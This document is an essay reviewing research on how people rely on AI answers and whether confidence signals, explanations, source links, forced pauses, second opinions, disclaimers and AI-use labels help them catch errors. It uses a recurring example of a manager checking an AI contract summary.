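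Most interviewees said they preferred percentages because they seemed exact. In the experiment, people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who saw "high" or "low" labels. People rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, whichever indicator they saw.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while the difference in trust between right and wrong answers became very large. We should expect this, because a forecast adds nothing once the result is known. Confidence signals are still useful, since the manager needs one before signing.

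Trust also fell more when an indicator had expressed high confidence, by an average of 0.57 points, compared with 0.41 for low confidence. These averages include right answers, which raised trust. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and that indicators should err on the side of caution. The difference is small, and may be partly because high-confidence indicators had already raised trust, so it had further to fall.

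None of these measures assesses reliance, because participants rated a screenshot and had no decision to make. The experiment therefore can't show whether a label would have stopped anyone from taking the wrong dose.

### Tone and warmth

A chatbot's friendliness may affect whether people accept its answers, even though it has no bearing on whether they are right. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions and gave them a chatbot that was right on three. For half the participants, the chatbot opened each answer with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the subject further. The rest saw the same content in neutral prose.

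When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it as people using the neutral one. That would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to 67%. The evidence is moderate at best. The effect was less clear when the researchers included right answers, and participants with the warm chatbot did not get significantly fewer questions right. The comparison was also weaker because people rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, against 5.7 for the warm one).

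Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, which was measured with a browser extension that logged the pages participants visited. Checking depended mainly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, and whether the answer was right had no detectable effect on checking. The experiment didn't include a confidence signal, which might have changed some of these habits.

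Earlier findings on warmth are mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and others in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse, and one by Xiao and others in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot.

Kim and colleagues found no sign that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" win trust by making a chatbot seem more human. Participants rated the system as equally human-like with and without them. Kim and colleagues do warn that the first person could strengthen a confident message as well as a doubtful one. If so, "I'm certain" in a friendly voice could be the most misleading combination, though none of these experiments tested it.

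### When a confidence signal helps

A confidence signal must separate right answers from wrong ones, and current signals do this imperfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a well-calibrated signal. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, the user would receive about 37 right ones and two wrong ones. The 61 withheld answers would include 38 right ones.

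The system could show those 61 answers with a hedge instead, but hedging has a cost too. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a first-person hedge on a wrong answer raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points (from 43.6% to 52.0%), while on a right answer it lowered accuracy by 3.0 (from 92.2% to 89.2%). For impersonal hedges, the gain was 15.2 points (from 32.8% to 48.0%) and the loss was 11.7 (from 94.8% to 83.1%). A hedge improves accuracy overall only if the share of right answers among those that carry it is below

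$$r^* = \frac{\text{gain on wrong answers}}{\text{gain on wrong answers} + \text{loss on right answers}}$$

This gives about 74% for the first-person hedge and 57% for the impersonal one. In the example, 62% of the doubtful answers are right. Adding a first-person hedge to all the doubtful answers would raise accuracy on them by about 1 point, and adding an impersonal hedge would lower it by about 1.5. Kim's estimates are too imprecise to justify choosing a phrase on this basis, and the calculation leaves out any effect on answers without a hedge. It does show that a fairly good signal can leave accuracy almost unchanged if it is attached to too many right answers.

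The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. When a mistake would be as serious as a wrong notice period, a hedge is worthwhile even on an answer that is very likely to be right. But if a system hedges every clause for this reason, the hedges don't help the manager choose what to check, so designers need to reserve them for clauses where a mistake would be serious.

The reader also has to understand the signal. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what a score represents and what evidence it comes from. For the contract summary, "Two clauses give different notice periods" would be harder to misread than "85% confident", and would direct the manager to the right part of the contract.

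Readers who understand a confidence signal also need to be able to act on it. Steyvers's participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one to offer. Kim's participants could search the web, and hedges helped them. Villavicencio's participants could search too, but many found the questions too hard to answer by searching.

U-Lens is meant to make it easier to act on doubt. It groups doubtful content into items to inspect, ranks them by priority, and gives a reason for concern and possible responses for each. Mei and colleagues compared it with ordinary confidence cues in an experiment where 18 people had limited capacity to verify a long answer before handing it over. With U-Lens, participants verified more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. The sample was small, and because U-Lens differed from the ordinary cues in several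 ways, the experiment can't show which feature helped.

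## Do explanations, sources and forced pauses help people catch errors?

An explanation helps people catch an AI system's errors if it makes those errors easier to find. Many written explanations don't, and people who read them accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Links to sources work somewhat better, although most people don't open them. Making people pause or give their own answer first also reduces over-reliance, but it takes extra time and often leads them to reject more good advice.

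### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose whether checking is worth the effort. A simple way to write this is that a person checks when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the person's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking would reveal the error, $L$ is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and $c$ is the cost of checking.

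In the contract example, checking a clause cost $2 of the manager's time, and the AI was wrong about one clause in a hundred. If a mistake in a minor clause costs $50, the expected loss is 50 cents, so checking isn't worth it. A link that opens the contract at the right clause might cut the cost of checking to 20 cents, which would make checking worthwhile.

An explanation can also make people check less. Suppose another clause has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost $500. The expected loss is $5, so the manager should spend $2 on the check. But if the summary includes a confident explanation of its figure, the manager's estimate of the chance of error might fall from 1% to 0.3%. The expected loss now looks like $1.50, so the manager skips the check, although the real chance of an error hasn't changed.

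### Explanations that expose the error

To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

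The highlighted route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy in mazes of 50 by 50. This fits the account, because tracing a highlighted line saves little effort compared with solving a small maze but a lot compared with solving a large one.

The next experiment gave the same route in words ("left, left, up, right, down"). People had to match each word to a square, and they over-relied on the AI more than with the highlighted route in both medium and large mazes. The written directions were no better than no explanation. In a third, exploratory experiment, the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

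People also seem to know which explanations save them work. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between 100 credits for solving a maze without an explanation and fewer credits for solving it with one. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

A maze is an unusually favourable case for explanations, though, because the highlighted route shows everything the AI's answer depends on, and anyone can see each error on it. But a chatbot's reasons for a 30-day notice period may be consistent, well written and false, and a reader could not tell from the text alone.

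### Explanations that argue for the answer

Gagan Bansal and others found no overall benefit from explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Some participants answered law school admission questions, in the experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, and others judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Each group had about 100 people. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and some groups also saw an explanation. This was a highlighted phrase or sentence that supported the answer for the reviews, and an argument of one or two sentences for the admission questions.

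On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% with highlighting. Explanations didn't clearly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person rather than a program chose the highlights. On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

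Bansal's team also tested a display that highlighted evidence both for and against the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was low. For example, if the AI had called a review positive, the display also highlighted the review's most negative sentence. People agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but their final accuracy did not clearly improve.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews, which took participants only about 17 seconds each to judge, were too easy for an explanation to save effort, and that the arguments about the admission questions were too hard to check. The explanations also differed in whether they could expose an error. A route through a wall proves the AI wrong, but a highlighted sentence can support a wrong answer and still be a real sentence from the review. Such highlights could leave $d$ low even if they were quick to read.

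### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually give reasons without being asked, and many now add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately and together. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both.

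| Shown with the answer | Right when Theta was right | Right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links without an explanation made people agree more with its right answers and less with its wrong ones.

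The format that produces the most right answers depends on how accurate the system is. With links alone, people's accuracy was 8.7 points higher when Theta was wrong and 6.5 points lower when it was right than with both an explanation and links. If people treated other systems the same way, the two formats would work equally well for a system that is right about 57% of the time. With a system that is right 90% of the time, people would get about 74% of answers right with the combination and 69% with links alone. Accepting every answer would give them 90%. Links alone could still be the better choice where a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction.

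The benefit of links came from a minority of users. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, and people who saw links but didn't open any were right 24.2% of the time. Careful people are probably more likely to click, so the links may have caused only part of this difference. People also spent longer on a question when they opened a link, an average of 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

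Participants got most of these questions wrong even after opening a link, although the links mostly led to accurate and relevant pages. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links also raised participants' average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Some participants said that links made an answer more credible just by being there. Fake or irrelevant links might have the same effect, even though opening them wouldn't help anyone check the answer.

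In Kim and colleagues' study, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. A contradiction is easy to check because both statements are on the page, yet most people missed or ignored it. Only three questions had contradictions, so other differences between the questions might explain part of the result.

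An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) asked non-experts to judge factual claims with AI advice and let them open the underlying evidence. Participants used the evidence in every version of the experiment, but less often when the system also gave a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed weak or flawed, so a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer is the most likely to keep readers from seeing the evidence against it.

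### How often users question answers in real conversations

People can open a source only if the answer provides one. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations with AI systems, each consisting of an AI answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these exchanges, which the researchers call "qualifying", the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

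In these qualifying exchanges, 31.9% of the answers invoked an outside authority, such as research, official reports or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The program that searched for appeals to authority counted too many: when a person reviewed a small sample of the answers it had flagged, about two thirds really contained one. Correcting for this lowers the share to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address. Invoking an authority and giving an address were almost unrelated, so users could infer very little from a phrase like "according to the official guidance" about whether the answer would include a link.

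In the data that Biswas and Lin used, 39.8% of the Perplexity answers with citation-like wording had no source attached, but some links may have been lost when the conversations were exported. Perplexity, a search engine, gave Kim and colleagues five to ten sources with every answer. The real gap between claimed and visible evidence could therefore be smaller than the measured gap.

Users questioned the AI in 28.7% of qualifying exchanges. Some asked for support ("What is your source?"), and others disputed the answer or corrected it. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned about 70% of the answers or more. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were almost three times as likely to be in this group as those that began with a request for help with writing. One likely reason is that technical answers are easier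 to check, since a programmer can run the suggested code and see it fail.

The logs don't record clicks or web searches, so the 28.7% isn't the share of AI answers that people check. A user who confirmed an answer elsewhere and moved on counts as accepting it, and a user who stopped replying isn't in the data. But "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though it only asks the same system again. The logs also don't show whether the answer was right, so some of the users who disputed an answer were probably wrong.

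Such data also cannot establish causes. Answers with a web address drew more questions than other answers, but a link might prompt doubt, or users who already have doubts might ask for a link. The conversations come from people who chose to share them, and the data end in October 2025. A language model sorted the users' messages. One reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's labels for requests for support and 92% of its labels for disputes, but nobody measured how many of these messages the model missed.

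### Answering first, waiting and asking for advice

An organisation can change when people see AI advice, rather than what the advice contains. Hospitals use checklists and short pauses before a diagnosis to make doctors think again, and psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on AI advice, with 199 participants.

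Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI gave a suggestion and an explanation, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some people saw the advice at once. With the forcing procedures, people either answered first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

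| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing procedures reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. The procedures also didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, they made people less accurate when the AI was right, with about 67% picking the right ingredient, compared with about 72% when people saw the advice immediately. On the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, over-reliance was 30% with immediate advice and 26% with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance.

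Participants rated the system as more complex when it used the forcing procedures (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted it slightly less, though chance could explain those differences. People who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction could let more errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with other people. On the full decision with a wrong AI, forcing improved the first group's results from 2% to 11%. The other group's improvement, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance. On the simpler choice of ingredient, both groups improved by about 20 points.

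The experiment found no clear difference between the three procedures, but they would take very different amounts of time at work. A 30-second wait would add 20 minutes a day for a manager who reads forty summaries. Advice on request takes almost no extra time, but a busy manager may click the button every time. Answering first would mean reading each contract before seeing its summary, which removes most of the reason for having one.

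Answering first can also make people hold on to wrong answers, as in the two-step experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the same with 27 people who solved visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing. Participants got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% right after seeing the AI's answer, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The more confident people were at the start, the less likely they were to switch to an AI answer that contradicted theirs. An explanation then raised their confidence but left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%.

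### Second opinions

A second opinion can show people that advice is uncertain when the first adviser doesn't say so. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Three groups also saw another person's judgement of each review. The researchers chose these other people so that they agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

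All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. The effect was larger on reviews the AI got wrong, but the AI got three times as many right, and overall accuracy didn't clearly change. People took longer to decide and became more confident in their correct decisions. A second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI model.

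Lu and colleagues think that second opinions helped so little because they often contradicted the AI when it was right. How often this happens depends on how accurate the AI and the second adviser are. Suppose each is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 37.5% of questions, and the AI is wrong in half of those cases, so a disagreement is a good reason to look again. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95% and the adviser's stays the same, they disagree on 27.5% of questions, but the AI is right in about 86% of those cases. Most disagreements would then be false warnings, like those the pilots got from the oversensitive fire alarm.

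A second AI model may be more accurate than a human colleague, but it is more likely to make the same mistakes as the first model. If both models misread the same badly scanned contract, their agreement will reassure the manager for no good reason, as matching verdicts did in the used-car experiment.

Letting people decide when to get a second opinion may work better. In a third experiment, 336 people could request one, and having this option didn't slow them down. Those who asked at least once over-relied on the AI less than similar people who had no second opinions. They also under-relied no more than those people, but only in the group where the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments because participants chose whether to ask.

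### Clarifying questions

Many AI systems now ask the user a question or two before answering. This can make the answer more suitable, but it seems to make people less careful with it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as finding a flat, planning a trip or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the AI system first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the written instructions.

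For example, the instructions for the smart lock required installation within a week. The system might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves or pay someone to do it, follow that preference, and still propose a plan that missed the deadline. Anyone could find the error by rereading the instructions.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, wrote fewer follow-up requests, and more often accepted them unchanged, including the wrong ones. Their general trust in the system was no higher. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the system had asked about, like the lock's installation, than an error elsewhere. They may have assumed that because the system had given them what they asked for, it had also handled the rest of that part.

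Clarifying questions save time and please users, but they also increase over-reliance. The experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the more personal recommendations that followed, though in real products the two usually come together. Questions that prompt users to think about the answer may reduce over-reliance. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which such questions helped people recognise flawed claims.

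### Planted errors as drills

Researchers plant errors to measure over-reliance, but a company could also plant them to keep its reviewers alert. Airport security services do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and tell the screeners afterwards which were fake.

When a system is rarely wrong, reviewers have little reason to check its output. Drills address this by planting errors for them to find. If a summary of a hundred clauses has one error, a manager who checks ten clauses has a 10% chance of finding it. If the company plants four more errors, the chance of finding at least one rises to 42%. The manager sees more often that checking is useful, and the company finds out how many errors its reviewers miss.

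A company that runs a drill probably has to reveal the errors afterwards, because students in a study by Jones and colleagues became warier of a bad AI adviser only when they learned the right answers. This evidence is indirect, since the students answered a few questions, while a drill would have to work on people who review documents for months.

The type of planted error would matter too. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, each of 21 people saw one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and another that misreported its source. Six found the broken requirement and only one found the misreported fact. If a company plants only errors that are easy to spot, its reviewers could get good at catching those and still miss harder ones.

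Drills also make reviewers spend time on errors that the system didn't make, and someone has to remove every planted error before the document goes out, or the drill causes the harm it was meant to prevent. Reviewers may conclude that the system is worse than it is and start rejecting good output. The company can reduce that risk by telling them how many of the errors were planted.

### The best aid depends on the task

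Cohen and colleagues compared several aids on two kinds of problem and found that an aid that worked well on one could work badly on the other. They used the visual puzzles again, with 100 new participants, and questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with another 80, all in groups of 20. Each person answered ten questions. One group of puzzle solvers had no AI, and the other groups got AI advice that was right on six of the ten.

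On the puzzles, every form of AI advice raised accuracy from about 25% to between 53% and 61%, with no clear difference between the forms. People who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5% of its errors, while those who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2%. The groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance. On the LSAT questions, written explanations from ChatGPT did best.

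| Shown with the AI's answer (LSAT) | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group given ChatGPT's explanations scored above the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They followed more right advice and also corrected more wrong advice, so their higher score came partly from being better at telling the two apart. They still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

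Written explanations may have worked better on the LSAT because they were easier to check. An LSAT question is itself a short text, so a reader can compare the explanation with it line by line. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to match words to shapes, much like the people who had to follow written directions through a maze.

The quality of the explanations is another possible reason. ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT questions, while an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote those for the puzzles. The expert explanations came from Bansal's team and were at most two sentences long, which may have given readers too little to check. Better models might write explanations that help with the puzzles too, or more persuasive ones that make errors harder to notice.

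## Do warnings and AI labels change how people use AI output?

General warnings that an AI system can make mistakes usually do little to change people's decisions, though they seem to help most when people can easily see the right answer for themselves. Disclosing that someone used AI has a more consistent effect. Readers tend to trust that person less, whether or not the work is accurate.

The two kinds of disclosure have different aims. A disclaimer is meant to make the system's users careful. An AI label is meant to inform readers, viewers or customers, who may never have used the system, about how the content was made. "AI can make mistakes" under the contract summary is a disclaimer. "Written with AI", added by the manager when forwarding the summary, is an AI label. Neither would alert anyone to the specific error in the notice period.

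### Does "can make mistakes" change what people do?

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording that ChatGPT displays. They gave 186 medical students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After picking one diagnosis, students saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT that supported the other, and they could switch. Some randomly chosen students also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the warning switched in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

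The data don't fully support the paper's title. The 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect runs from less than half the odds of switching to more than two and a half times the odds, so the warning could have substantially reduced or increased switching. Students also rarely took the advice, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer, as in other two-step experiments. This left little for the warning to prevent. Both diagnoses were defensible, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

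*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same disclaimer on 603 US adults. Most of them read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Participants then rated their agreement with statements on the subject. People who read the article agreed with its position more than people who read an unrelated one. Adding the disclaimer after the article had no detectable effect on their agreement or on their trust in AI-generated information.

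Another group first read a 174-word explanation of how AI tools pick up human biases and invent facts. The explanation lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but they agreed with the article about as much as everyone else.

In a second experiment, with 620 people, a 77-word correction did reduce agreement. It stated that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. People who got both the correction and a longer version of the warning agreed with the article's position about as little as people who had never read its arguments. A direct comparison showed no clear difference between the warning and the correction, so the warning alone may have had a small effect. But a correction only works after somebody has found the error, and a company that had found the wrong notice period would fix the summary instead.

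### A case where warnings worked

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) got a better result with an easier task. They asked 175 university students to imagine being clinicians and to sort images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 images and was wrong on ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The students then sorted another 25 images without the AI.

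| Told beforehand about the AI | Errors on images the AI got wrong | Errors on similar images without the AI | Average guess at the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations … are wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% of the recommendations … are correct" | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% | 22% |

The two messages contain the same information, but only students who read the one about errors did clearly better than students given no figure, and only in the second half of the task with the AI. By then, students given no figure were following the AI's bad advice more often than at the start, while those who had read about its errors stayed cautious. The differences after the AI was removed could be due to chance. The warning didn't make students worse on the images that the AI got right.

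The AI's real error rate was 16.7%. Students who were given no figure made the closest guesses but also the most errors, so knowing roughly how often a system fails may not be enough to make people look for its failures.

In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about possible errors and biases also made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes once they worked alone. But in a third experiment, people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

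The simplest explanation for the different results is how much effort checking takes. People check when the loss they expect from an error outweighs that effort, and a warning can raise only how likely they think an error is. In the tissue task, people only had to look at the picture to check, so a little more suspicion was enough. Spearing's readers would have needed to know some economics to find the flaws in the article, and many probably didn't.

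Suppose a mistake in a contract clause would cost $100, and a warning raises a manager's estimate of the chance of an error from 1% to 2%. If checking would certainly reveal an error, the expected loss from not checking rises from $1 to $2. The manager still won't check if finding the clause in forty pages takes $5 worth of time. If a link to the clause cuts that cost to $1.50, the manager will check with the warning but not without it.

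Even explicitly telling people to be suspicious of AI advice does not reliably help them judge it. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports four experiments in which some participants were told to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice. The instruction improved people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, measured by $d'$, in one experiment. In the other three, it had no effect or a slightly harmful one.

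A warning would be more useful if it made people suspicious of the answers most likely to be wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review 18 studies and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they cover. They find work by Ángel Cabrera and others more promising. That work gave users descriptions of the kinds of case on which an AI system tends to fail, which improved error detection in three different tasks. For the contract summary, such a description might be a note that the system often misses later amendments. The supplier has to know where its system fails to write such a note, and the note will help little with errors that follow no pattern.

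### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues separate reliance from scepticism and verification, two earlier steps that a warning might change. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, though a person can try this and still miss the error.

A warning can therefore fail at several points. The manager may not notice it. The manager may notice it and suspect the summary, but have no time to open the contract. Or the manager may open the contract, read the renewal clause instead of the termination clause, and feel reassured. In all these cases the manager signs, so a researcher who recorded only the signature couldn't tell which problem to fix.

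All 18 studies in the review examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. Spearing and colleagues measured reliance and something close to scepticism, and found that their longer warning changed the latter but did not clearly change reliance.

Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jessica Bo and others in which 400 people got AI advice on law school admission questions and on estimating quantities from pictures. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance in some versions, as did two other measures. But none of the three generally improved appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

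### What people want from a warning

Most people already know that AI systems make mistakes, so a warning about mistakes gives them little new information. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Seventy per cent thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never did.

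Kelley and colleagues showed people possible notices and let them highlight phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. "Verify the results" got about four helpful marks for every unhelpful one, while "AI can make mistakes" got about 1.5. Some respondents wanted more detail than "verify" provides, including quick ways to check. Others objected that having to check defeated the purpose of using AI. The researchers advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to give clear instructions for checking.

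These are preferences, and people may like a notice that doesn't protect them. Respondents also liked being told that AI was "constantly improving", which could easily make them less careful. Kelley and several fellow researchers work at Google, which has to write such notices for its own products. Blanchard and colleagues point out that companies often advertise a system as reliable while warning that it may be wrong, and that the advertising can cancel out the warning.

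Three quarters of the people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking AI output said they did so at least sometimes. Observed behaviour looks less careful, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment on links never opened one. Both findings can be right, because someone who checks one answer in twenty still checks "sometimes". About 11% of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. That works for absurd answers but would miss a plausible error, such as an incorrect notice period of 30 days.

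### Habituation and the appearance of honesty

Habituation is the gradual loss of response to something that keeps happening without consequences. Users are especially likely to habituate to disclaimers because the same words appear under every answer. If a system is right 98 times in 100, 98 of every 100 warnings are false alarms, and users may learn to ignore them. A constant warning also can't help users choose which answers to check, whereas a good answer-specific confidence signal can.

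Some companies may have cut back on warnings, at least on health questions. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study of how models from OpenAI, Google and other developers answered 500 health questions and analysed 1,500 medical images. About 1% of the outputs from 2025 included a warning that the system wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Showing fewer warnings could slow habituation if companies kept them for the riskiest answers, but a rate of 1% across medical questions suggests they probably don't.

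A disclaimer might even raise trust. Buyers sometimes trust a salesperson more for admitting a product's flaw, and users could read "this may be inaccurate" as a sign that a system is honest or knows its limits. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports comments suggesting this effect from an exploratory study of 52 people. Each person rated about ten short texts on finance, medicine or AI, with no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence.

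The ratings are weak evidence for either idea. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them at 3.40 out of 5 when it was bold and 3.26 when it was a banner. They still rated its influence at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't have properly measured the disclaimer's influence. The disclaimer's position made no statistically clear difference. Todkar suggests that participants had learned to ignore banners, but the study didn't track attention over time, and participants saw only ten texts in one sitting, too few to show the effect of long exposure.

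A disclaimer could raise trust in AI by making it seem more honest. Spearing's disclaimer had no detectable effect on trust, which suggests that this doesn't generally happen, although it may have reassured some readers and put off others, so that the two reactions cancelled out. The possibility is a reason to test a disclaimer before relying on it, but there is little evidence that disclaimers commonly make over-reliance worse in this way.

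Evidence about medical disclaimers is similarly uncertain. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 invented chatbot conversations on problems such as chest pain and rashes. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, but the survey can't isolate those effects because the disclaimers' wording varied and the conversations with and without them differed in other ways.

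### The trust penalty for disclosing AI use

People who disclose that they used AI lose some of their audience's trust, according to 13 experiments on individuals and organisations reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025). *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) notes that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Requiring everyone to disclose may therefore not prevent the loss.

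According to *LLM or Human?* by Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), Schilke and Reimann trace the trust penalty to legitimacy, the sense that somebody is doing a job in the accepted way. A client who pays a lawyer for advice may expect the lawyer to have written it and may object to an AI draft even if every sentence is right. People with a more positive view of AI lost less trust.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, found a similar drop with the text held constant. In their experiment, 261 people in Japan read texts such as an apology, a news report and a passage from a novel, and rated the supposed author. The researchers then told them that AI had written or edited a certain percentage of the text, and they rated the author again. (AI had in fact written all of it.)

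Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence, warmth and likability generally fell after the disclosure, most of all for personal and social writing. Participants explained that the text now seemed less sincere or that the author had made less effort. Those who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Participants rated the same author before and after the disclosure, so some may have lowered their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

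It can be reasonable for readers to trust a thank-you letter less after learning that AI wrote it, because part of the letter's value is the effort behind it. A manager reading a contract summary mainly needs the correct notice period, so the writer's effort matters only if it makes the summary more reliable.

### The incentive to stay silent

Schilke and Reimann also compared people who disclosed their AI use with people who were exposed by someone else. Those who were exposed lost more trust, so disclosure is the better choice for someone who expects to be found out, though silence may look better to someone who doesn't.

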